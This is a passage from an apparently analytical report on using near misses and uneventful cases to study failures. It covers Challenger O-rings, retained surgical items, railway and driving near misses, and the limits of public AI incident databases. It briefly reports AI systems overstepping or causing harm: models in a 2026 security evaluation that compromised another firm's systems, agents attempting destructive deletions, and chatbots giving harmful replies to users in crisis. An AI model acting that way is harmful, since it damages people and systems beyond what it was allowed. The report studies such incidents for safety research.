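All four cold flights had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. (The Commission wrote 3 of 20, but the boosters from one of those flights sank, so nobody could inspect their O-rings.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250.

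No one could have learned this from the seven damaged flights alone. If all 16 undamaged flights had been cold, damage would have occurred on 4 of 20 cold flights and all 3 warm ones, and cold weather would have looked protective.

The result also depends on what counts as damage. The table covers only the field joints, which connect the booster segments. The nozzle joints also had O-rings, and the flight-by-flight record in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* lists nozzle damage on several warm flights. Counting those raises the number of warm flights with damage from 3 to at least 8 of 19. All four of the coldest flights would then have damage by chance about 1 time in 18, which is much weaker evidence. The nozzle joint had a safer backup seal, which was a reason to treat it separately, but an analyst should decide which joints to count before looking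 at the temperatures.

### From damage to disaster

Dalal and colleagues estimated at least a 13% probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited until it was 60°F. No earlier flight had ended in such a failure, so they had to base the estimate on less serious events.

The National Academies' calculation, which its authors offered only as an illustration, shows how this works. It starts with the probability that hot gas erodes the main O-ring in a given field joint at temperature *t*, fitted to all 23 flights:

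P(erosion) = 1 / (1 + e^−(8.3 − 0.17*t*))

This gives about a 3% chance of main-ring erosion in each joint at 70°F, 13% at 60°F and 95% at 31°F. Gas had blown past 7 of the 24 eroded main rings, and in 2 of those 7 cases it had also eroded the backup ring. Multiplying 0.95 by 7/24 and 2/7 gives a probability of about 0.08 per joint that the backup ring erodes at 31°F. Nobody had data on how often an eroded backup ring fails completely, because it had never happened. If the probability is one in four, the chance that at least one of the six field joints fails is about 11%, with a 90% interval from 1% to 12%.

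So the uneventful flights helped only with the first step, by showing that cold made erosion more likely. The later steps rest on a handful of near misses, except for the last, which rests on engineering judgement.

Even the first step is a long extrapolation. The 90% interval for erosion at 31°F runs from 50% to 100%, because the coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, argue that models of this type are inherently unsuited to forecasting outside the range of the data. They propose a model that combines the flight record with experts' judgement of how strongly temperature matters. Their criticism applies to the size of the risk at 31°F. It doesn't affect the pattern between 53°F and 81°F, which already gave a reason to wait for warmer weather.

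### What the engineers had that night

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed the engineers for not presenting such a comparison and argued that one clear plot of all the flights would have stopped the launch. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch, reply that the engineers couldn't have drawn it. They had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights, the ones at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985, along with much other data that might explain the damage, and received none of it.

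Comparing the flights would have required O-ring temperatures as well as air temperatures. When flight 51-C launched, the air was 64°F, but the O-rings were an estimated 53°F after days of unusual cold. Working out the ring temperature for every flight would have taken considerable time, and nobody had done it while temperature seemed irrelevant.

The engineers instead based their argument on the severity of the damage and on how the rings behaved in the laboratory. On the 53°F flight, gas had blown past two main rings and left jet-black soot over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. On the 75°F flight, the soot was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees. In a bench test, engineers squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then drew the plates slightly apart. The ring stayed in contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But four ground firings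 with the rings at 47°F to 50°F had produced no leaks.

The engineers therefore recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at any previous launch. Thiokol's managers first agreed, then reversed the recommendation after NASA asked them to reconsider.

The accounts conflict about what temperature data people had. The Commission and Dalal and colleagues describe a comparison of the damaged flights by temperature, which would require a temperature for all seven. Robison and colleagues say the engineers had temperatures for two. Boisjoly, who co-wrote that paper, had a personal stake in the question, but its point about record-keeping is persuasive. If that point is right, the uneventful flights were missing because nobody had calculated their temperatures, and a better chart would not have supplied them. A company that reconstructs the details of an AI agent's run only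 after something breaks will likewise lack data on its uneventful runs.

The full comparison also might not have stopped the launch. Robison and colleagues say that NASA in effect asked Thiokol to prove the flight unsafe, and 23 flights that had all returned safely could not prove that. But the comparison would have supported a stricter rule. The engineers set their limit at 53°F because of one alarming flight, while the full record shows damage on every flight below 65°F.

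### Objects left inside patients

Surgeons occasionally leave a sponge or an instrument inside a patient. Hospitals try to prevent this by having staff count everything before and after an operation. Earlier reviews had described series of these accidents without establishing what caused them.

In *Risk Factors for Retained Instruments and Sponges after Surgery*, Gawande, Studdert and colleagues (2003) compared patients who had instruments or sponges left inside them with other surgical patients. They searched a malpractice insurer's claims and incident reports from 1985 to 2001 and found 60 possible cases, 54 of which were confirmed by medical records. The insurer covered a third of the physicians in Massachusetts. For each case, they listed at least ten patients who had had the same type of operation in the preceding six months, at the same hospital where possible, and picked five at random.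 They obtained complete records for 235 comparison patients, an average of 4.4 per case.

An advantage of the design is that hindsight could not have shaped most of the notes made during the operations, because they were written before anyone knew that something had gone wrong. In half of the cases, doctors took at least three weeks to find what had been left behind, and they found it by the day after surgery in only three of the 54 cases.

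| | Object left behind | Comparison patients | Adjusted risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency operation | 33% | 7% | 8.8 (2.4 to 31.9) |
| Unexpected change in the operation | 34% | 9% | 4.1 (1.4 to 12.4) |
| More than one surgical team | 15% | 7% | 3.4 (0.8 to 14.1) |
| Change of nursing staff during the operation | 58% | 43% | 1.9 (0.7 to 5.4) |
| Staff counted sponges and instruments | 67% | 79% | 0.6 (0.03 to 13.9) |

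(The figures given as risk ratios are odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios here because the accident is rare.) Heavier patients were also at higher risk, probably because a larger body has more room for something to get lost.

Nursing staff changed during 58% of the cases for which the records showed it and 43% of the comparison operations. Someone with only the 54 cases might have suspected these changes first, since a sponge could get lost at a handover. The difference could be due to chance, though the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fivefold increase in risk. The groups also differed only modestly on two possible signs of tiredness. A third of the cases took place after hours, compared with a quarter of the comparison operations, and the cases lasted only eight minutes longer on average. Emergencies stand out because they were so rare among the comparison patients.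 A reviewer of the cases alone might not have put them first, because two thirds of the accidents happened in operations that were not emergencies.

### Did counting help?

The failures alone could support opposite conclusions about counting. Staff recorded no count in a third of the cases, which suggests that hospitals should enforce counting. But staff did count in the other two thirds, and 88% of the counts with a recorded result were marked "correct" while an object was still inside the patient, which suggests that counting doesn't work.

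The odds of a missing count were about twice as high among the cases as among the comparison patients (18 to 36, against 47 to 181). Emergencies may explain some of this apparent benefit of counting, because staff were more likely to skip the count in emergencies, which are also dangerous for other reasons. After Gawande and colleagues adjusted for this, the association was no longer statistically significant.

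After adjustment for emergencies, the interval for the effect of counting runs from a 97% reduction in risk to a fourteenfold increase. That range is too wide to show whether counting raises or lowers risk, so the result isn't evidence that counting is useless. Gawande and colleagues also write that it doesn't mean counts are unimportant.

The matching probably contributed to the uncertainty. Eleven of the cases followed the repair of cuts or tears after childbirth, and staff never counted sponges after those repairs. Each comparison patient had the same type of operation, so those matched to these 11 cases presumably had no count either. A matched group in which nobody counted provides no information about counting, so only about seven uncounted cases were informative. Matching by type of operation was sensible for studying emergencies, but it removed much of the variation in counting.

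The study also can't show how often a count prevented an accident, because a patient never becomes a case if a short count leads the surgeon to find the missing sponge before closing. Fourteen comparison patients had a count that staff did not record as correct. Some of these may have been near misses that the count caught and others false alarms in which staff miscounted, and a study of counting would need to distinguish them.

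Gawande and colleagues recommended counting in every operation anyway, including after childbirth. That advice rests on how counting works and on an existing professional standard more than on the comparison. They also suggested X-raying high-risk patients before they leave the operating room, and here the comparison patients did supply a number. Earlier research had put the overall risk at about 1 in 1,500 operations on an open abdomen or chest. The risk in emergencies is then:

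(1 / 1,500) × (33.3% / 6.8%) ≈ 1 / 306

Finding one object would take about 300 X-rays at $100 each, or $30,000, while the average claim cost the insurer $52,581. The estimate is rough because the 6.8% emergency rate comes from patients matched to the cases by type of operation, and emergencies may be more or less common among open operations in general. X-raying only emergencies would also miss the two thirds of cases that were not emergencies.

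Later studies cast doubt on the main finding. Other researchers repeated the design with 30 cases and 131 comparison patients in *Retained foreign bodies after surgery* (2007), and with 59 cases and 118 comparison patients in *Retained surgical items a problem yet to be solved*. *Risk factors for retained surgical items*, a meta-analysis, pooled three case-control studies and found that neither emergency surgery nor body-mass index, two of the three factors Gawande and colleagues had identified, was significantly associated with the accident. Seven other factors were associated with higher risk. The meta-analysis recommended large prospective studies of particular measures, including universal counting and X-rays.

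The original result for emergencies was based on 18 cases and 16 comparison patients, and even the lower end of its interval was more than double the risk. A small comparison study can therefore correct a review that covers only failures, but its own results may also need correction. The insurer's files may also have affected the result, since they contain only accidents that led to a claim or a report. If patients or physicians were more likely to file one when the accident followed an emergency, the association would look stronger than it was.

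### Do near misses and accidents share causes?

Accidents are often too rare to study statistically, so safety managers collect near misses and try to remove their causes. This helps prevent accidents only if near misses and accidents have the same causes, an assumption called the common cause hypothesis. Heinrich, who worked in the insurance industry, proposed it with little evidence in a 1931 book on industrial accidents. The book's 1980 edition rejected it for confusing what makes accidents frequent with what makes them severe, but by then it was well established among safety professionals.

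In *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), psychologist Linda Wright concluded that nobody had properly tested the hypothesis that near misses and accidents have the same causes. To test it, she collected 240 incidents from one British railway company. Some had caused death or injury, some had caused damage, and the rest were near misses. Wright coded all of them with the same list of 21 causal factors, assigning 750 codes, or about three per incident. Three factors differed significantly in frequency between the groups: training, procedures, and mistakes that came from a lack of knowledge. Wright called this "qualified support" for the hypothesis.

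Finding no significant difference between two groups does not show that they are the same. Suppose the incidents had split evenly into three groups of 80. A factor present in 8 near misses and 16 injuries would be twice as common among the injuries, but the difference would still not be significant at the usual 5% level. On the other hand, 21 tests at that level would produce about one significant difference by chance, so one of the three significant differences might not be real.

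Wright's incidents also came from different sources, some from management reports, which included formal inquiries, and others from a voluntary scheme in which drivers reported problems confidentially and gave interviews. A driver's account and a formal inquiry's report might well describe the same gap in training differently. The three factors that differed all concern knowledge or instruction, so differences in reporting could explain at least part of the result.

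Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, tested the hypothesis again on Dutch railways, using cases in which a train passed a stop signal. The pattern of causes was the same in accidents and near misses. This result supports the hypothesis more fully than the British one, perhaps because it concerns a single kind of error. A signal passed at danger may or may not lead to a collision, depending on whether another train is in the way.

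In aviation, *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) restates the hypothesis more strictly, in terms of networks of influences. Poor training and time pressure could each be as common in near misses as in accidents, yet occur together only in the accidents. A count of separate factors would not show that difference.

The common cause hypothesis concerns one of the comparisons in the previous section, harmful malfunctions against near misses. If the hypothesis holds exactly, no factor affects whether a malfunction ends in harm, so the odds ratio in that comparison is 1 for every factor. Safeguards meant to limit damage would then make no difference to whether a malfunction causes harm. The hypothesis does not cover what leads to malfunctions. For example, if poor training appeared in 30% of railway accidents, 30%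 of near misses and 30% of uneventful journeys, the hypothesis would be true even though training made no difference to safety. None of these studies included uneventful journeys or flights.

### Near-crashes on the road

Researchers have compared crashes and near-crashes with ordinary driving. In *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (2010), Guo, Klauer and colleagues used recordings from about 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors for roughly a year. The cars recorded more than ten near-crashes for every crash. The researchers found no evidence that the two had different causal mechanisms, and places or conditions with more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes.

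Adding near-crashes to the cases made estimates of risk much more precise, but it also tended to make risk factors look weaker than they did for crashes alone. To see why this can happen, suppose a habit triples the rate of crashes and doubles the rate of near-crashes, and drivers without the habit have ten near-crashes for each crash. Over the distance in which those drivers have 1 crash and 10 near-crashes, drivers with the habit would have 3 crashes and 20 near-crashes. The combined ratio is 23/11, or about 2.1, which is much closer to the ratio of 2 for near-crashes than to the ratio of 3 for crashes.

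This fits the railway results better than simply accepting or rejecting the common cause hypothesis. Near misses and accidents can have the same kinds of causes, but the strength of those causes can differ. In a review with few incidents, near misses may therefore show which factors matter while understating how much those factors contribute to harm. Guo and colleagues recommended near-crashes mainly for small studies that would otherwise have too few crashes to analyse.

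### Reading a near miss as a success

Even if near misses carry useful information, the people who see them may draw the wrong lesson, as happened with the O-rings too. NASA designed the joint expecting no erosion. After erosion appeared, managers set limits on how much was acceptable, and accepted more as further flights came back safely. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme, told the Commission that tests had shown a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst damage to a field joint so far was 0.053 inches, which he called a factor of two and a half. A questioner pointed out that earlier flight reviews had relied on a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches against a limit of 0.095, a margin of about 5%.

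In August 1985 managers told NASA headquarters that the seal problem was critical but that it was safe to keep flying. That December, a Thiokol engineer wrote to the company's project director asking for the erosion problem to be closed, although nobody had fixed it, and the director then asked NASA to close it. Asked why, the engineer told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." The tracking system then listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was an error, and it did not come up as an open constraint at Challenger's flight review.

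Others in the same companies saw the same flights as warnings. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice-president of engineering that people could die if one recent leak were repeated in a field joint. Some people therefore learned the right lesson from the near misses, but the organisation continued the flights.

In experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and was saved only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager much as they rated the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In a second task, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than people who knew of none. This is a form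 of the outcome bias described earlier, but it affects decisions about future risks as well as judgments of past ones.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of serious danger.

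The experiments and the airline data therefore conflict on whether people learn from near misses, but both can be right if people learn from the ones that frighten them and discount the rest. Airlines also have regulators, trained investigators and reporting rules, which the people in the experiments did not have. The airline study can't separate the effects of these, and it compares airlines' records over time instead of assigning near misses at random.

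You can't reliably judge how much a near miss can teach by how alarming it looks. An AI agent that tries to delete a customer's database and hits a permission error will probably prompt an investigation. If an agent picks the wrong one of two similar folders and it happens to be empty, the mistake may not even be logged, though the next folder it picks by mistake could be full.

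## Public databases of AI incidents

Many reviews of AI incidents take their cases from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both depend mainly on news reports, and neither is designed to collect deployments in which nothing went wrong. They can supply cases for the "harm" column of a two-by-two table, but only cases in which the harm became public.

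### How the two databases collect events

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article or other public document through a web form. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to include a specific event only if it caused or nearly caused harm that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without an AI system. The entries are public allegations, and the editors don't rule on whether they are true.

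A few people submit a large share of the reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that a handful had each submitted hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors. The contents therefore depend partly on what those people look for.

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026. By late September, the database's front page (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*) showed an entry numbered 1697, but that number isn't a count of incidents because editors retire the numbers of duplicate entries.

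The OECD's monitor is automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. The monitor takes in about 1,000 AI-related events a day, and language models sort them into incidents (harm happened), hazards (harm could plausibly follow) and unrelated events. The OECD gives two different estimates for the combined number of incidents and hazards, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be treated as a separate event, so a lawsuit months later could count as a second incident.

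The web page for the OECD's AI incident monitor doesn't give a total. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) screened the monitor's reports from January 2016 to September 2026 for actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents. Another 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection.

The share of entries that are near misses is uncertain. *CSETv0*, an early coding of 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, classed 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear, so near misses could be between 15% and 59% of that sample. The OECD's monitor counts near misses as hazards, along with anything else that could plausibly lead to harm.

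The AI Incident Database also leaves out many of the near misses that would be most useful for studying safeguards. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because its built-in safeguard worked as intended.

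This rule could completely hide a safeguard's benefit. In the earlier example of a stop mechanism, comparing harms with near misses gave an odds ratio of (10/20) / (90/80), or 0.44. If the mechanism itself contained 50 of the 90 near misses, the database would leave those out, and the odds ratio would become (10/20) / (40/80), or 1. The mechanism would then appear to have no effect, even though it prevents half the harm.

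Neither collection includes uneventful deployments. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to exclude sources that describe no harm or near harm, and the OECD's models discard events they class as unrelated. The discarded events wouldn't make good comparison cases, because they are other news about AI.

The AI Incident Database can still support comparisons when it includes cases with both outcomes. Richards and colleagues compared entries that had an official response with entries that had none to learn when developers and deployers publicly acknowledge an incident. They found that having an identifiable company to blame was not associated with better accountability. Many incidents at large technology companies drew little or no formal response.

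### The filters between a harm and an entry

A harm has to pass through several filters before it appears in a database, and each filter favours some harms over others.

| Filter | What has to happen | Harms more likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | Sudden, visible harms, and harms in closely monitored deployments |
| Attribution | Someone connects it to an AI system and an organisation | Harms from obvious AI products, such as chatbots and driverless cars |
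| Recording | Someone keeps evidence of it | Harms in deployments with good logs |
| Disclosure | The evidence becomes public | Harms to outsiders, who can complain or sue |
| Capture | A journalist covers it and a database picks it up | Dramatic harms, harms at famous companies and harms reported in English |
| Scope | It fits the database's definition | Harms that happen in a single event |

Detection can fail even at the most advanced AI companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with too few safeguards, and its models compromised another AI company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) states that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Before that, a reviewer might have counted some of those firms' evaluations as uneventful.

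People may know that AI was involved in an incident without knowing whose system it was. Chincholikar and Chawla examined 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026, and in 398 of them the only actors named were generic or individual rather than identifiable firms. Reviewers can't look up the safeguards of an unnamed organisation, so studies of safety practices tend to leave these incidents out.

Richards and colleagues cite several critics who argue that media reports of AI harms generally lack the technical detail developers need to avoid repeating a mistake. The AI Incident Database has tried to fill this gap by inviting companies to respond, but only 48 of the 962 incidents in Richards and colleagues' sample had a response.

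Companies rarely disclose their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their study. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of several serious agent incidents in 2026 only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. A company that discloses its incidents can therefore look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

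California's collision reports provide a rare check on how much the AI Incident Database misses, because the state requires companies testing driverless cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares those reports with the database's driverless-car entries from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22 collisions, and the two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12).

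The study also used each source to sort the months into six phases, ranging from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to rare incidents under effective control. The sources agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Differences in scope probably explain part of the mismatch, since the database series includes crashes of Tesla cars under human supervision and some incidents outside California.

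Some harms are never counted as incidents because they can't be tied to a clear event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) describe a backlog of "issues" that built up in the AI Incident Database's review queue because the database defines an incident as a specific event. An algorithm that slightly lowers the ranking of thousands of job applicants may do more harm than a chatbot's single offensive reply, but an editor would find it harder to say when the harm happened and who was harmed.

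Small differences at each filter can compound into a large bias. Suppose 60% of harms at companies with monitoring pass each of three filters (detection, recording and disclosure), compared with 40% at companies without it. Harms at the monitored companies are then 0.6³ / 0.4³, or about 3.4, times as likely to reach the database. By the selection-bias formula, monitoring that halves the odds of harm would appear to raise them by about 70%, even if the reviewer sampled the harmless deployments perfectly. The bias could also go the other way if companies with good monitoring fix problems quietly before journalists hear of them.

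### What companies tell investors

Company filings give a detailed but partial view of which incidents companies disclose. Companies listed in the US must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 of these companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

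| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence, without a clear description of the incident | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Even the general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. In the other 194, it matched only one of them. The few specific disclosures mostly involved large sums of money or formal legal and regulatory action. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless-car business, Cruise.

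Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search by reading every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure, and found nothing they had missed. They stress that a missing disclosure doesn't mean a company broke the law, since an incident can harm people without mattering much to investors.

The figure of 4 in 307 doesn't show how many incidents stay secret, because all 307 were already public. To estimate what the database misses, researchers could collect incidents from company filings and check how many the database contains. The database probably misses a larger share of all incidents than of those in filings, because journalists are more likely to cover an incident that costs a company hundreds of millions of dollars.

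Filings also cover some kinds of harm much more often than others. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents for which they had company filings from before and after the event. For half of them, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before or after the incident. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to things like democratic processes or the information people rely on. A reviewer who took cases from filings would mostly study failures that threaten the company itself.

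In the same study, companies had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 852 of the 1,901 incidents (45%). This can't show whether identifying a risk in advance helps a company avoid it, because there is no matching figure for companies and periods without incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues have released their data, which cover 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A researcher could use the data to look up what other companies using similar systems were disclosing at the time of each incident. All 328 companies had at least one incident at some point, so the researcher would still need to add companies that had none.

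### Estimating how much harm each use does

Several groups have tried to supply the denominator that the databases lack. Mengesha and colleagues begin with the question "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subjects at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to count and T is the timeframe. In their main example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, the opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is the chatbot encouraging or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

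Mengesha and colleagues then estimate the harm and the amount of use from the best evidence available. The first tier of evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports. The second combines several partial sources, and the third is a range from experts. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the researchers use the fourth tier and give no estimate.

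The two trends together determine one of four trajectories.

| | Use rising | Use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

They leave a question unclassified if the evidence can't establish one of the trends.

The jump in recorded self-harm conversations from the first section, from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, shows why recorded counts need this treatment. Of the twelve matching entries for 2025, six described individual cases, three described safety tests and three were composites, each covering many conversations. Two of the composites account for nearly all of the increase. One reported an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other reported an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. In the OECD's monitor,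 77 entries matched for 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates, only three cases remained, compared with one for 2024.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated the totals another way. They started with OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to all US chatbot users, whose number they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They estimated the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which suggested about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

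| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful or inadequate reply | 60% | 33% |

Use tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per conversation fell by about 44%. Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as "mitigating". When they allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, they gave "mitigating" a probability of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

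Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the total number of conversations by OpenAI's percentage of bad replies, so their estimate of harm per conversation is that same percentage. The fall from 60% to 33% is therefore OpenAI's measurement of its own successive models, averaged over each year and applied to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI's tests used especially challenging conversations, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million may be too high.

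*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* makes similar adjustments for driverless cars and deepfakes. The number of driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27).

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the study estimates use from the number of stars programmers gave eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site where stars mark projects people like. It also adjusts for the number of Google searches for "deepfake". The raw number of incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted figure had already jumped in March 2022, and it stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. The jump persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions. However, stars measure interest among programmers,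 so if people switched to commercial deepfake apps, use would grow without any new stars. The adjusted figure would then rise even if each deepfake did no more harm.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how incidents per unit of use have changed for generative AI as a whole. (Trout works for an AI insurance company.) They built an index of incidents from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's content-moderation figures, and Anthropic's account bans and reports of child-abuse material, and compared it with an index of use based on users, messages, computation and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew about 3.8-fold and the use index about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the data series.

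Leaving out series can show whether one or two of them account for the result, but not whether the series share a bias. Journalists probably don't write 19 times as many stories about AI failures when people use AI 19 times as much, and courts and moderation teams also have limited capacity. The ratio could therefore fall even if each use remained just as harmful. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting heavily affects the database series. They also acknowledge that the incident index mixes harms with near misses. An account ban, for example, may mean that a safeguard worked.

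The OECD uses a simpler denominator, all news about AI, and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of that news. But this share measures media attention, so a month of stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower it without making any system safer.

### Why a falling rate doesn't show what worked

Even if harm per conversation did fall by 44% between 2024 and 2025, the trend can't show which change in training or which safeguard helped. OpenAI replaced its default model in August 2025 and updated the new one in October, and each model probably differed from the previous one in many ways.

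The rate can also fall without any change in safety because the mix of users changes. Suppose chatbots give harmful replies in 10% of conversations with users in crisis and 1% of conversations with everyone else. With a million conversations of each kind, the overall rate is 5.5%. If conversations with everyone else grow to 5 million the next year and each group's rate stays the same, the overall rate falls to 2.5%.

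Comparison systems can help show whether a safety measure worked, which a company's own trend can't show by itself. Suppose one company starts showing a crisis hotline number, and its rate of harmful replies falls from 60% to 33%. If the rate at similar companies that don't show the number falls from 60% to 35%, the hotline number probably made little difference. If their rate stays at 60%, the hotline number may well have helped.

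The public-health study reports that deepfake risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, and that later, broader measures such as the EU AI Act had no such effect. It concludes that rules work when they reach the platforms where deepfakes spread. This is plausible, but the study follows a single series over time and has no comparison platform without such a policy. Recorded deepfake incidents were also close to zero in those years, so a few more or fewer could have changed the series considerably.

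### Could incident matching find comparison deployments?

In August 2026, the AI Incident Database published a method that alerts companies to past incidents resembling what they are doing now (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, 2026). The method might also help reviewers find similar deployments that did no harm. Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risks, developed the method. The company employs Kornilova and sponsors the database.

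Trustible's method matches incidents to a company's AI systems by intended use. Matching by product name works badly because people use the same model for many unrelated purposes and different models for the same purpose. A language model writes a short statement of intended use for each incident, phrased as if someone had written it before deployment, and another for each system in the company's inventory. Software measures how similar the statements are in meaning. An incident in which a coding tool produced unlicensed code can match a coding assistant built on a different system.

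A reviewer could run the search in reverse, starting with an incident and looking through company inventories for systems with the same purpose. Unlike an incident database, an inventory can list systems that have never caused harm. The statements of intended use leave out details of controls and reviews, which Kornilova and colleagues consider noise for this task. This omission also helps the reviewer, who shouldn't match systems on the safeguard under study.

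The matches would still be only candidates until the reviewer found out whether each system was running at the time of the incident, how much people used it, which safeguards it had and whether it had really done no harm. Kornilova and colleagues warn that the lack of a matching incident doesn't mean a system is safe, since the database mostly contains events that drew media or academic attention. Companies may also keep much of the necessary information confidential. For the incident itself, the reviewer would often have only news reports, which may not cover safeguards.

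The account of the failure might also affect how the language model describes the system's purpose. One incident in the database involves a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. Given that report, a model might describe the chatbot's purpose as "advising vulnerable people", while the operator's inventory might have listed it as "answering common questions". The search would then find systems that were riskier than the chatbot seemed before it failed.

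The largest problem is likely to be that the inventories come from companies that pay for risk-management software, which are probably more careful than average. In the earlier example of independent testing, the odds ratio was (40/10) / (40/60), or 6. If only 20 of every 100 systems in the inventories lacked testing, instead of 40, the odds ratio would be (40/10) / (20/80), or 16, and testing would look far more protective than it is. The method would be more reliable within one large organisation that keeps its own incident log, because the harmful and harmless systems would come from the same inventory and staff could look up the safeguards of both.

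## Driverless cars, where miles and crashes are both counted

Reviewers of driverless cars can use miles driven without a crash as their comparison cases, so they don't have to search company inventories for harmless deployments. Driverless cars have better comparison data than any other AI application. In the United States, companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. Government agencies also count crashes and miles for human drivers, which gives researchers a baseline.

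The data still have a large gap. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that companies have to report crashes but not miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its competitors don't, so outsiders generally can't work out how often their cars crash per mile. The crash reports also depend on companies' honesty. In 2024 the regulator announced a consent order with Cruise, which General Motors owned, for failing to fully report a crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

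### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

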